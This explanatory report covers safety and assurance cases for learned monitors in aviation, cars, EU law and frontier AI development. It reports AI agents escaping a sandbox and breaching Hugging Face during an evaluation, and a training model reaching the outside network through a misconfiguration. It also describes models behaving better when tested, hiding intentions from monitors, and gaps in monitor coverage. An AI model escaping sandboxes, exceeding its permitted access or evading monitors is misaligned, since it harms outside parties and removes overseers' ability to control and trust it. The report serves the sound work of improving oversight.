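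No one has tested how teams respond to bypasses as thoroughly as the classifiers themselves. Anthropic's contests measured how long people took to find a bypass, and the public demonstration deliberately excluded repairs. In a useful trial, testers would plant a new bypass without telling the response team, then record how long the team took to notice it, repair it and check that the repair hadn't created another vulnerability.

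Every repair produces a new classifier. If the developer updates it daily, most of the hours in a red-team report were spent attacking versions no longer in use. The developer has to keep paying people to attack the current version, as well as replaying recorded attacks.

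## Standards, assurance cases and the decision to deploy

After testing, someone has to decide whether the results justify relying on the monitor for a particular job. Engineers in several industries set out their reasoning in an assurance case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. They usually call it a safety case if it concerns only safety.

### Claims, evidence and argument

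Rushby divides the basis for certification into claims, evidence and argument. The claims specify the possible harms and the acceptable level of risk. The evidence consists of tests, analyses and reviews, and the argument is the reasoning for why the evidence supports the claims.

Traditional standards prescribe the evidence but leave largely unstated what it is meant to establish. For the most critical airborne software, DO-178B required tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Rushby observes that it isn't clear whether this evidence should show thorough testing, good requirements or the absence of unintended functions. Such tests would show almost nothing about the chatbot's classifier, because a neural network's behaviour depends on its weights and very little on branches in the program, so a single request runs nearly all of its code. The developers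 could quickly complete the prescribed tests without learning how many dangerous requests the classifier misses.

In a safety case, the developer has to state and defend a claim. The approach began in the UK, after inquiries into several disasters in the petrochemical industry. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) quotes the UK Ministry of Defence's definition, which ties a case to "a given application in a given environment". A case therefore doesn't carry over to a new use, and neither does a readiness level. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes the debate about safety cases for the most advanced AI systems as nascent.

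A developer with a free choice of evidence may choose only the favourable part. Rushby's remedy is to write each doubt into the case as an explicit assumption:

A₁, …, Aₙ, S ⊢ R

A proof can show that system S meets requirement R if assumptions A₁ to Aₙ hold. Engineers can then ask what would make each assumption false, what would follow, and whether a program could check it during operation. Some assumptions are hard to check this way. In 2005, a computer on a Boeing 777 near Perth restarted while two of its accelerometers were faulty, although its restart procedure assumed that at most one would be. The autopilot then reacted to essentially random readings. Rushby doubts that a monitor could have checked this assumption directly, because a system can't always detect which of its components are faulty.

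### A case for the gyroscope monitor

Suppose the spacecraft team wants to replace its weekly review, which catches 80 of every 100 developing faults. The monitor and the controllers together have to catch at least that many. The team has tested the monitor on 120 faults, some recorded and some simulated, and it raised the alarm early enough in 108 of them.

| Part of the case | What the team writes | What would defeat it |
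|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A gyroscope fails before controllers can switch to the spare | The spare has the same developing fault |
| Credit | The monitor replaces the weekly review | Controllers also drop a check that the case assumes they keep |
| Detection | Timely alarms for 108 of 120 faults | Many of the 120 are near-copies, or the training data came from the same simulator |
| Response | Controllers switched correctly in 90% of drills | Drills took place in the daytime with a full crew |
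| Coverage | The monitor runs whenever the gyroscopes do | The monitor stops during software updates and nobody notices |
| Validity | The telemetry matches the test data | A sensor or the data format changes |

The measured figures multiply to 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, just above the target. But 12 misses in 120 tests are consistent with a true detection rate as low as about 84%, at 95% confidence, and 0.84 × 0.9 is 76%. The team's own evidence therefore doesn't support the claim, even without the doubts in the right-hand column. The team could collect more faults, train the controllers or keep a monthly review. Without the written argument, it might have compared the 90% detection rate with the review's 80% and cancelled the review.

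A second program can check for several of the doubts and raise an alarm, for example if the monitor stops running or the telemetry is not in the expected format. It can run these two checks every minute. No program can check whether the simulated faults resemble real ones, so the assurance case needs to name a person who will reassess this after every real fault.

### More credit needs stronger evidence

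The evidence a monitor needs depends on which precautions its owners give up. Suppose a machine fails dangerously once in 1,000 tasks, and its owners accept one unstopped failure in 100,000 tasks. An existing inspection that misses 1% of failures already meets that target without a monitor.

| Credit taken | Highest acceptable miss rate for the monitor | Tests without a miss, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
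| None, because the inspection stays as it is | Any | 0 |
| Partial, with a cheaper inspection that misses 10% | 10% of the failures that the inspection misses | about 30 |
| Full, with no inspection | 1% | about 300 |
| Full, on a machine that fails ten times as often | 0.1% | about 3,000 |

In the second row, the team must test the monitor on failures that the cheaper inspection misses, since those may be harder to detect than average. The last row is the most relevant to AI developers. A developer that releases a more dangerous model because it trusts the classifier takes more credit for the classifier than one that only drops an older safeguard.

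*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* distinguishes inability cases from control cases. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model can't do serious harm even if someone tries to misuse it. This argument doesn't rely on classifiers, so flaws in them can't invalidate it. Once the model has dangerous capabilities, the developer needs a control case, which depends on the safeguards. The developer may then need extensive evidence about a classifier that previously required none, even though only the model behind it has changed.

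### Learning assurance in aviation

EASA uses the term "learning assurance" for its approach to learned components. Developers have to show, with enough confidence, that they have found and corrected the errors in the learning process and that the component will perform as required on data it hasn't seen. In a 2026 paper for the International Civil Aviation Organization, EASA lists what this involves, including written requirements, robustness tests and controls on how developers collect, select and label data. EASA also says that a learned model's behaviour can't be separated from its data and training process. The evidence for a crack monitor would therefore include a record of the training data, which NASA's readiness table doesn't include.

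EASA has turned part of this guidance into proposed rules, NPA 2025-07. The agency told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that the proposal ranks systems by how much authority they have, and also by their safety impact. It initially limits how critical an AI system may be and doesn't allow a system in a certified environment to learn while operating. Developers can retrain offline, as NASA's engineers do with the Inductive Monitoring System, and release updates through a documented process. The limit on criticality is the larger obstacle for a learned monitor, because the most valuable maintenance credits concern parts whose failure could be catastrophic.

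The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants stricter conditions. It told Halldale that a system is unsuitable for use in aircraft safety systems if nobody can understand or track its inputs, processing and decisions. Taken literally, this would exclude most neural monitors, including ones that advise a mechanic who then inspects the part. Explanations help the mechanic, but a good test record is stronger evidence that the alarms are worth checking.

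The rules were still incomplete in September 2026. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that comments on the proposal closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation. Separately, EASA (2026) took comments until 12 August on a new edition of its concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and systems that work with no human present.

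Applicants would still have difficult work to do even if the rules were complete. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that EASA gives only limited guidance on translating assumptions about operation into evidence about a learned component. For example, an applicant with a crack monitor might assume that the aircraft flies mostly short routes in cold weather. The applicant then has to turn this assumption into ranges of load, temperature and sensor noise, and show that the training and test data cover them.

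SAE and its European counterpart EUROCAE have been writing a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324, for developing aeronautical products that contain machine learning. It would give applicants an agreed process to follow, as DO-178 does for ordinary software. It was still a draft in 2025.

### Cars, machines and a method from York

In December 2024, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI in cars. A PAS is a specification that ISO issues faster than a full standard. Under ISO/PAS 8800, developers must derive safety requirements for the AI component from those of the vehicle, manage datasets throughout their life cycle, analyse how the component could fail and monitor it on the road. They must then combine the results in an assurance argument. ISO/PAS 8800 supplements the existing standards for vehicle electronics and doesn't set a minimum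 detection rate.

ISO/IEC TR 5469 (January 2024) covers AI and functional safety in general. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system responding correctly. The report classifies uses of AI by their influence on safety, and AI technologies by how well existing standards can handle them. It sets no requirements for products, but the same committees have been developing a specification, TS 22440, that would set them. A learned monitor that can shut down a press would fall into the most demanding kind of use, while one that only helps engineers plan maintenance would face less scrutiny.

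The Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), which Richard Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published in 2021, is the most practical of these documents for writing an assurance case. It has six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage supplies a template for part of the argument and a list of evidence to attach. In the scope stage, the gyroscope monitor's team would record the weekly review as the precaution at stake. In the data stage, the team would explain why the 120 faults represent the ones the spacecraft will have. AMLAS is voluntary guidance, and a team can fill in every template with weak reasons.

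All of these documents require developers to describe the conditions of use and relate their data to those conditions. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains why the data never cover the conditions completely. The data in effect specify what a learned component should do, and nobody can collect data for every combination of inputs. Safety therefore depends on the component behaving sensibly on inputs that fall between its training examples, and some learning methods don't reliably produce components that do. The documents can require developers to look for gaps in the data but can't guarantee that none remain.

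| Document | Status | Force |
|---|---|---|
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Proposal, awaiting EASA's responses in September 2026 | Would become binding or semi-binding rules |
| EASA concept paper | New edition went out for comment in 2026 | Guidance |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Draft in 2025 | Would be an industry standard |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published 2024 | Voluntary unless a customer or regulator requires it |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Published 2024 | Information only |
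| AMLAS | Published 2021 | Voluntary guidance |

### A simple monitor around a learned function

ASTM F3269, a standard practice for aircraft, covers run-time assurance, in which engineers use a simple, thoroughly verified monitor to watch a complex function that may be learned. This reverses the usual arrangement, in which a learned monitor watches a conventional machine. When the complex function approaches a limit, a switch hands control to a simple recovery function. Engineers have to verify the monitor, switch and recovery function to the standard that the hazard demands, but they can accept much weaker evidence for the complex function.

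Suppose a learned program drives a baggage vehicle at 10 metres per second, and a monitor must stop the vehicle before it crosses a painted line. The brakes engage half a second after the monitor triggers, then slow the vehicle by 2.5 metres per second every second. The vehicle travels 5 metres before the brakes engage and another 10²/(2 × 2.5) = 20 metres while stopping, so the monitor has to trigger at least 25 metres before the line. An engineer can check this rule completely without knowing anything about the learned program, provided the position sensor works and the ground isn't icy.

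Developers can express more dangers as simple rules than they might expect. Rushby explains that a monitor can catch something bad happening but can't establish that something good will eventually happen. Adding a deadline solves this, so "the fuel pumps should run" becomes "the fuel pumps should run at least once an hour". He also argues against monitoring the detailed requirements of certified software, because the software nearly always meets them. Engineers should instead take the rules from the analysis of how the whole system could cause harm.

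The guarantee weakens when the simple rule depends on a learned component for its inputs. The National Academies give the example of a car that may drive itself only on freeways, in daylight and in good weather. Satellite positioning can confirm the road, but detecting fog may require machine vision, which makes mistakes. Although the rule "stop in fog" is easy to verify, the program that detects fog has all the weaknesses of a learned monitor. Where sensing is uncertain, the National Academies suggest a graded response, such as slowing down until the camera gets a better view. A graded response also makes false alarms less disruptive.

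No such rule exists for a chatbot's answers, but one exists for some actions of AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. For example, a firewall that blocks all traffic to the internet is a simple monitor with a simple response, and engineers can verify it without judging what the agent intends.

### When European law treats a monitor as a safety component

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, defines a safety component as a part of a product or AI system that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. Most learned monitors with real authority fit this definition, but that alone doesn't bring them under the Act's strict rules for high-risk systems.

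Under the EU AI Act, a monitor built into a regulated product is high-risk if the law requires an outside body to assess that product. Monitors used as safety components in critical infrastructure, such as electricity supply and road traffic, are also high-risk. The Act's preamble gives water-pressure monitoring as an example, but excludes components used only for cybersecurity. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, control data quality, keep logs, allow for human oversight and achieve suitable accuracy.

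The Act leaves aviation safety to separate aviation legislation, which has to take the high-risk requirements into account. EASA wrote NPA 2025-07 in response to those requirements. The gearbox monitor's developer would therefore deal with EASA.

The EU has also postponed the high-risk duties. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as infrastructure, and on 2 August 2028 for safety components of regulated products, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). A company installing a learned water-pressure monitor in late 2026 doesn't yet have to meet these duties, but it will probably still be using the monitor when they begin.

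A chatbot's classifier usually falls outside the high-risk category, because a general chatbot isn't one of the regulated products. The Act requires developers of the largest models to assess and reduce systemic risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers this work for the company's released models. It covers models in internal use only in some cases, where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight.

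### A safety case for misuse safeguards

The hypothetical developer that Clymer and colleagues describe also uses its red-team results to decide whether to release an AI assistant. It argues that the assistant, with its safeguards, doesn't raise the expected harm from one kind of misuse above a threshold. It calculates this harm from the time that the safeguards add to an attack, together with experts' estimates of how long novices would be willing to spend on an attempt and how the chance of success grows with time spent.

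In an invented example, 1,000 people a year attempt a harmful project. Of these, 900 give up after one month and 100 after six.

| Situation | Successes among the 900 | Successes among the 100 | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| Safeguards that take two months to evade | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Safeguards that take two weeks to evade | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

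If the maximum acceptable increase is 0.5 a year, safeguards pass if they take attackers two months to defeat, which gives an increase of 0.4, and fail if they take two weeks. Most of the benefit in this example comes from the people who give up early. A classifier can therefore be worth having even if determined attackers eventually defeat it, but it can lose most of its value when somebody publishes a shortcut.

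The result depends on the experts' guesses about patience and success, for which there is hardly any data. If 200 people instead of 100 were willing to spend six months, the same two-month safeguards would fail. Clymer and colleagues ask for conservative estimates throughout. The case also depends on the assumptions that the red team is more capable on average than the novices, that the test requests represent real attempts, and that the model behaves in tests as it does in use. The last assumption would be false if a model recognised the tests and behaved better during them.

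Anthropic published a report of this kind in May 2025, when it activated its AI Safety Level 3 protections for Claude Opus 4. The protections are mainly meant to keep the model from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic activated them as a precaution, without having established that the model needed this level of protection. It argued that it had made the model harder to jailbreak, could detect jailbreaks that still occurred, and would keep improving its defences. Anthropic counted each layer as partial protection, so a single jailbreak doesn't defeat the argument. Clymer and colleagues propose converting the red team's hours into an estimate of harm, which Anthropic's report doesn't do.

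### OpenAI's gate before training

Most safety cases concern release, but OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the model's later deployment.

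The documentation has to cover the model's training, the sandbox (the isolated environment where the model runs) and live monitoring. Bu Shuqing describes the review in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. After the training team writes its case, another employee looks for weaknesses in it and writes a dissent report with an independent estimate of the risk. The team has to reply to the report. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. If new information, such as the discovery of a security flaw, undermines the case, the company should be ready to pause every affected run.

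OpenAI wants the monitors to have high recall (detection rate). If nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically. This is a sensible default because the model no longer keeps running when a tired or absent engineer fails to respond. It also means that each false alarm takes up either a responder's attention or training time. The published accounts don't specify an acceptable false-positive rate.

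Other requirements protect the monitors. The Indian Express reports that automated graders shouldn't see a model's step-by-step reasoning, because a model rewarded for harmless-looking reasoning could learn to hide its intentions from the monitor. Developers should store agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them. They should also track how often models recognise that they are being tested, and set a limit above which they won't train a model further.

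In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz considers the list a large improvement on current practice but doubts that completing it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He is wary of relying on a list of known risks. He also wants developers to treat an attempted violation as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. This would help assess monitors, because attempts are far more common than successful escapes and would supply some of the real unsafe cases that test sets lack.

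By November 2026, OpenAI had begun to apply the idea more widely. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI writes that it has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before public release. It relies most on sandboxes and monitoring during research because it knows least about the model's behaviour at that stage. It also evaluates "monitorability", which is how reliably a monitor can detect unsafe behaviour from the model's reasoning and actions. A safety case for a monitor therefore also needs evidence about the monitored model, and a new model can weaken the case by revealing less of its reasoning.

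OpenAI's leaders later proposed capability thresholds for the whole industry. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models passed an agreed level of capability. The criteria for passing the first threshold would focus on how well people can monitor the models, which OpenAI has found becomes harder as capability rises. The proposal does not specify who would enforce the thresholds.

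### Monitors that did not cover the work

In an attack lasting from 11 to 13 July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, reported in August that the agents had been taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation and were supposed to be isolated from each other. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the company established only on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack.

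Before the incident, OpenAI monitored its high-risk internal deployments and its frontier reinforcement learning. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI afterwards extended this monitoring to more activity involving tools, including all evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as its Sol model. The July evaluation therefore seems to have been largely unmonitored, and the monitors' accuracy on other workloads made no difference to it.

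Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when OpenAI replayed the recorded activity through the expanded system, it alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Under OpenAI's new rules, responders should pause the activity if they can't show within another 30 minutes that such an alert is false, so the pause would have come more than a day before the breach.

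Like NASA's replay of the Columbia launch, this shows that the records contained enough information for an early warning. However, the accounts do not report the false alarm rate on ordinary evaluations.

An incident in September gives better evidence, because the expanded monitoring was live. A model in training exploited a misconfigured internet address system and reached the outside network. The monitor flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still going. The monitor did not prevent the escape from the sandbox, but people could respond within the hour.

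Gaps in coverage can cause a monitor to miss more dangerous actions than poor accuracy does. A monitor that catches 95% of dangerous actions where it runs will catch only 57% of the total (0.6 × 0.95) if 40% of dangerous actions happen in workloads without it. Improving its accuracy to 99% would raise the total to 59%, while extending the original monitor until only 10% of dangerous actions happen outside it would raise the total to about 86%. A test set drawn only from monitored workloads would not show the gain from extending coverage, because the monitor would catch 95% of dangerous actions in those workloads both before and after.

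Monitoring costs money, which is one reason developers leave some uses of their models unmonitored. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used by the models it watches. Some gaps are deliberate. The method of Clymer and colleagues requires testing the assistant without its safeguards to find out how dangerous it would be. The sandbox has to prevent harm during that test, so the case for running it should not rely on the monitor unless a separate one stays on. By November, OpenAI was monitoring frontier models in "most" settings, including every internal deployment with tools. A reviewer should ask for a list of the remaining settings.

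### Who should check the case

Developers have good reasons to assess their own monitors. They know the system, have the raw data and can test a new classifier on the day they finish it, whereas an outsider first has to arrange access and learn the system. Some evidence, such as working jailbreaks or instructions for weapons, is also dangerous to share. OpenAI uses its dissent report to bring in a critic with these advantages.

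The critic and the leaders who can veto a run still work for the company. A company under commercial pressure may choose a test that is easy to pass without anyone intending to deceive. Mowshowitz would extend the veto to the board and to members of the technical staff, so that the decision doesn't rest with one level of management. Outside assessors reduce the conflict of interest further if they have enough information to disagree.

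On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with the outside organisations Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz reproduces many of the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Depending on the assessment, the organisations can get access to unreleased models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and the staff responsible for them. Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. One claim it will assess is that any reasoning by a model about undermining its developers would be detectable. Every monitor that reads a model's reasoning relies on this assumption.

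OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from Apollo's reports, including evidence for a conclusion, but it can't ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the removals limit its conclusions. It can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that these terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September. The restrictions seem tolerable for a first trial, but they would be a serious problem if a government or a customer treated the reports as certification, because readers can't assess evidence that was removed at OpenAI's request.

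Private assessors may also come to depend on the companies that give them access. In its comments on a developer's proposal for a new market of private assessors, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) suggests that a government-run service could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier developers. But a government would have to recruit scarce specialists, and its priorities can change with an election. The institute thinks liability for severe harm is what would give the proposal's other duties consequences, and notes that the proposal includes it only as a principle. According to Mowshowitz, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027. This could make assessments easier to compare, but the companies being assessed would have a large say in the standard.

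Outside auditors don't need to repeat all of the developer's work. They add the most where the developer has an incentive to be generous to itself, such as choosing the test cases, setting the pass mark before the test and deciding which failures count. Coverage is especially easy to audit. If auditors choose 60 workloads at random from the company's computing records and find the monitor running on all of them, they can conclude with 95% confidence that it is missing from no more than about 5% of the workloads in those records. They could then plant a harmless imitation of an attack in a few of the 60 and see whether anyone responds. Because the records have to include every workload, the auditors should compile the list from electricity or processor use rather than from the monitoring team's own inventory.
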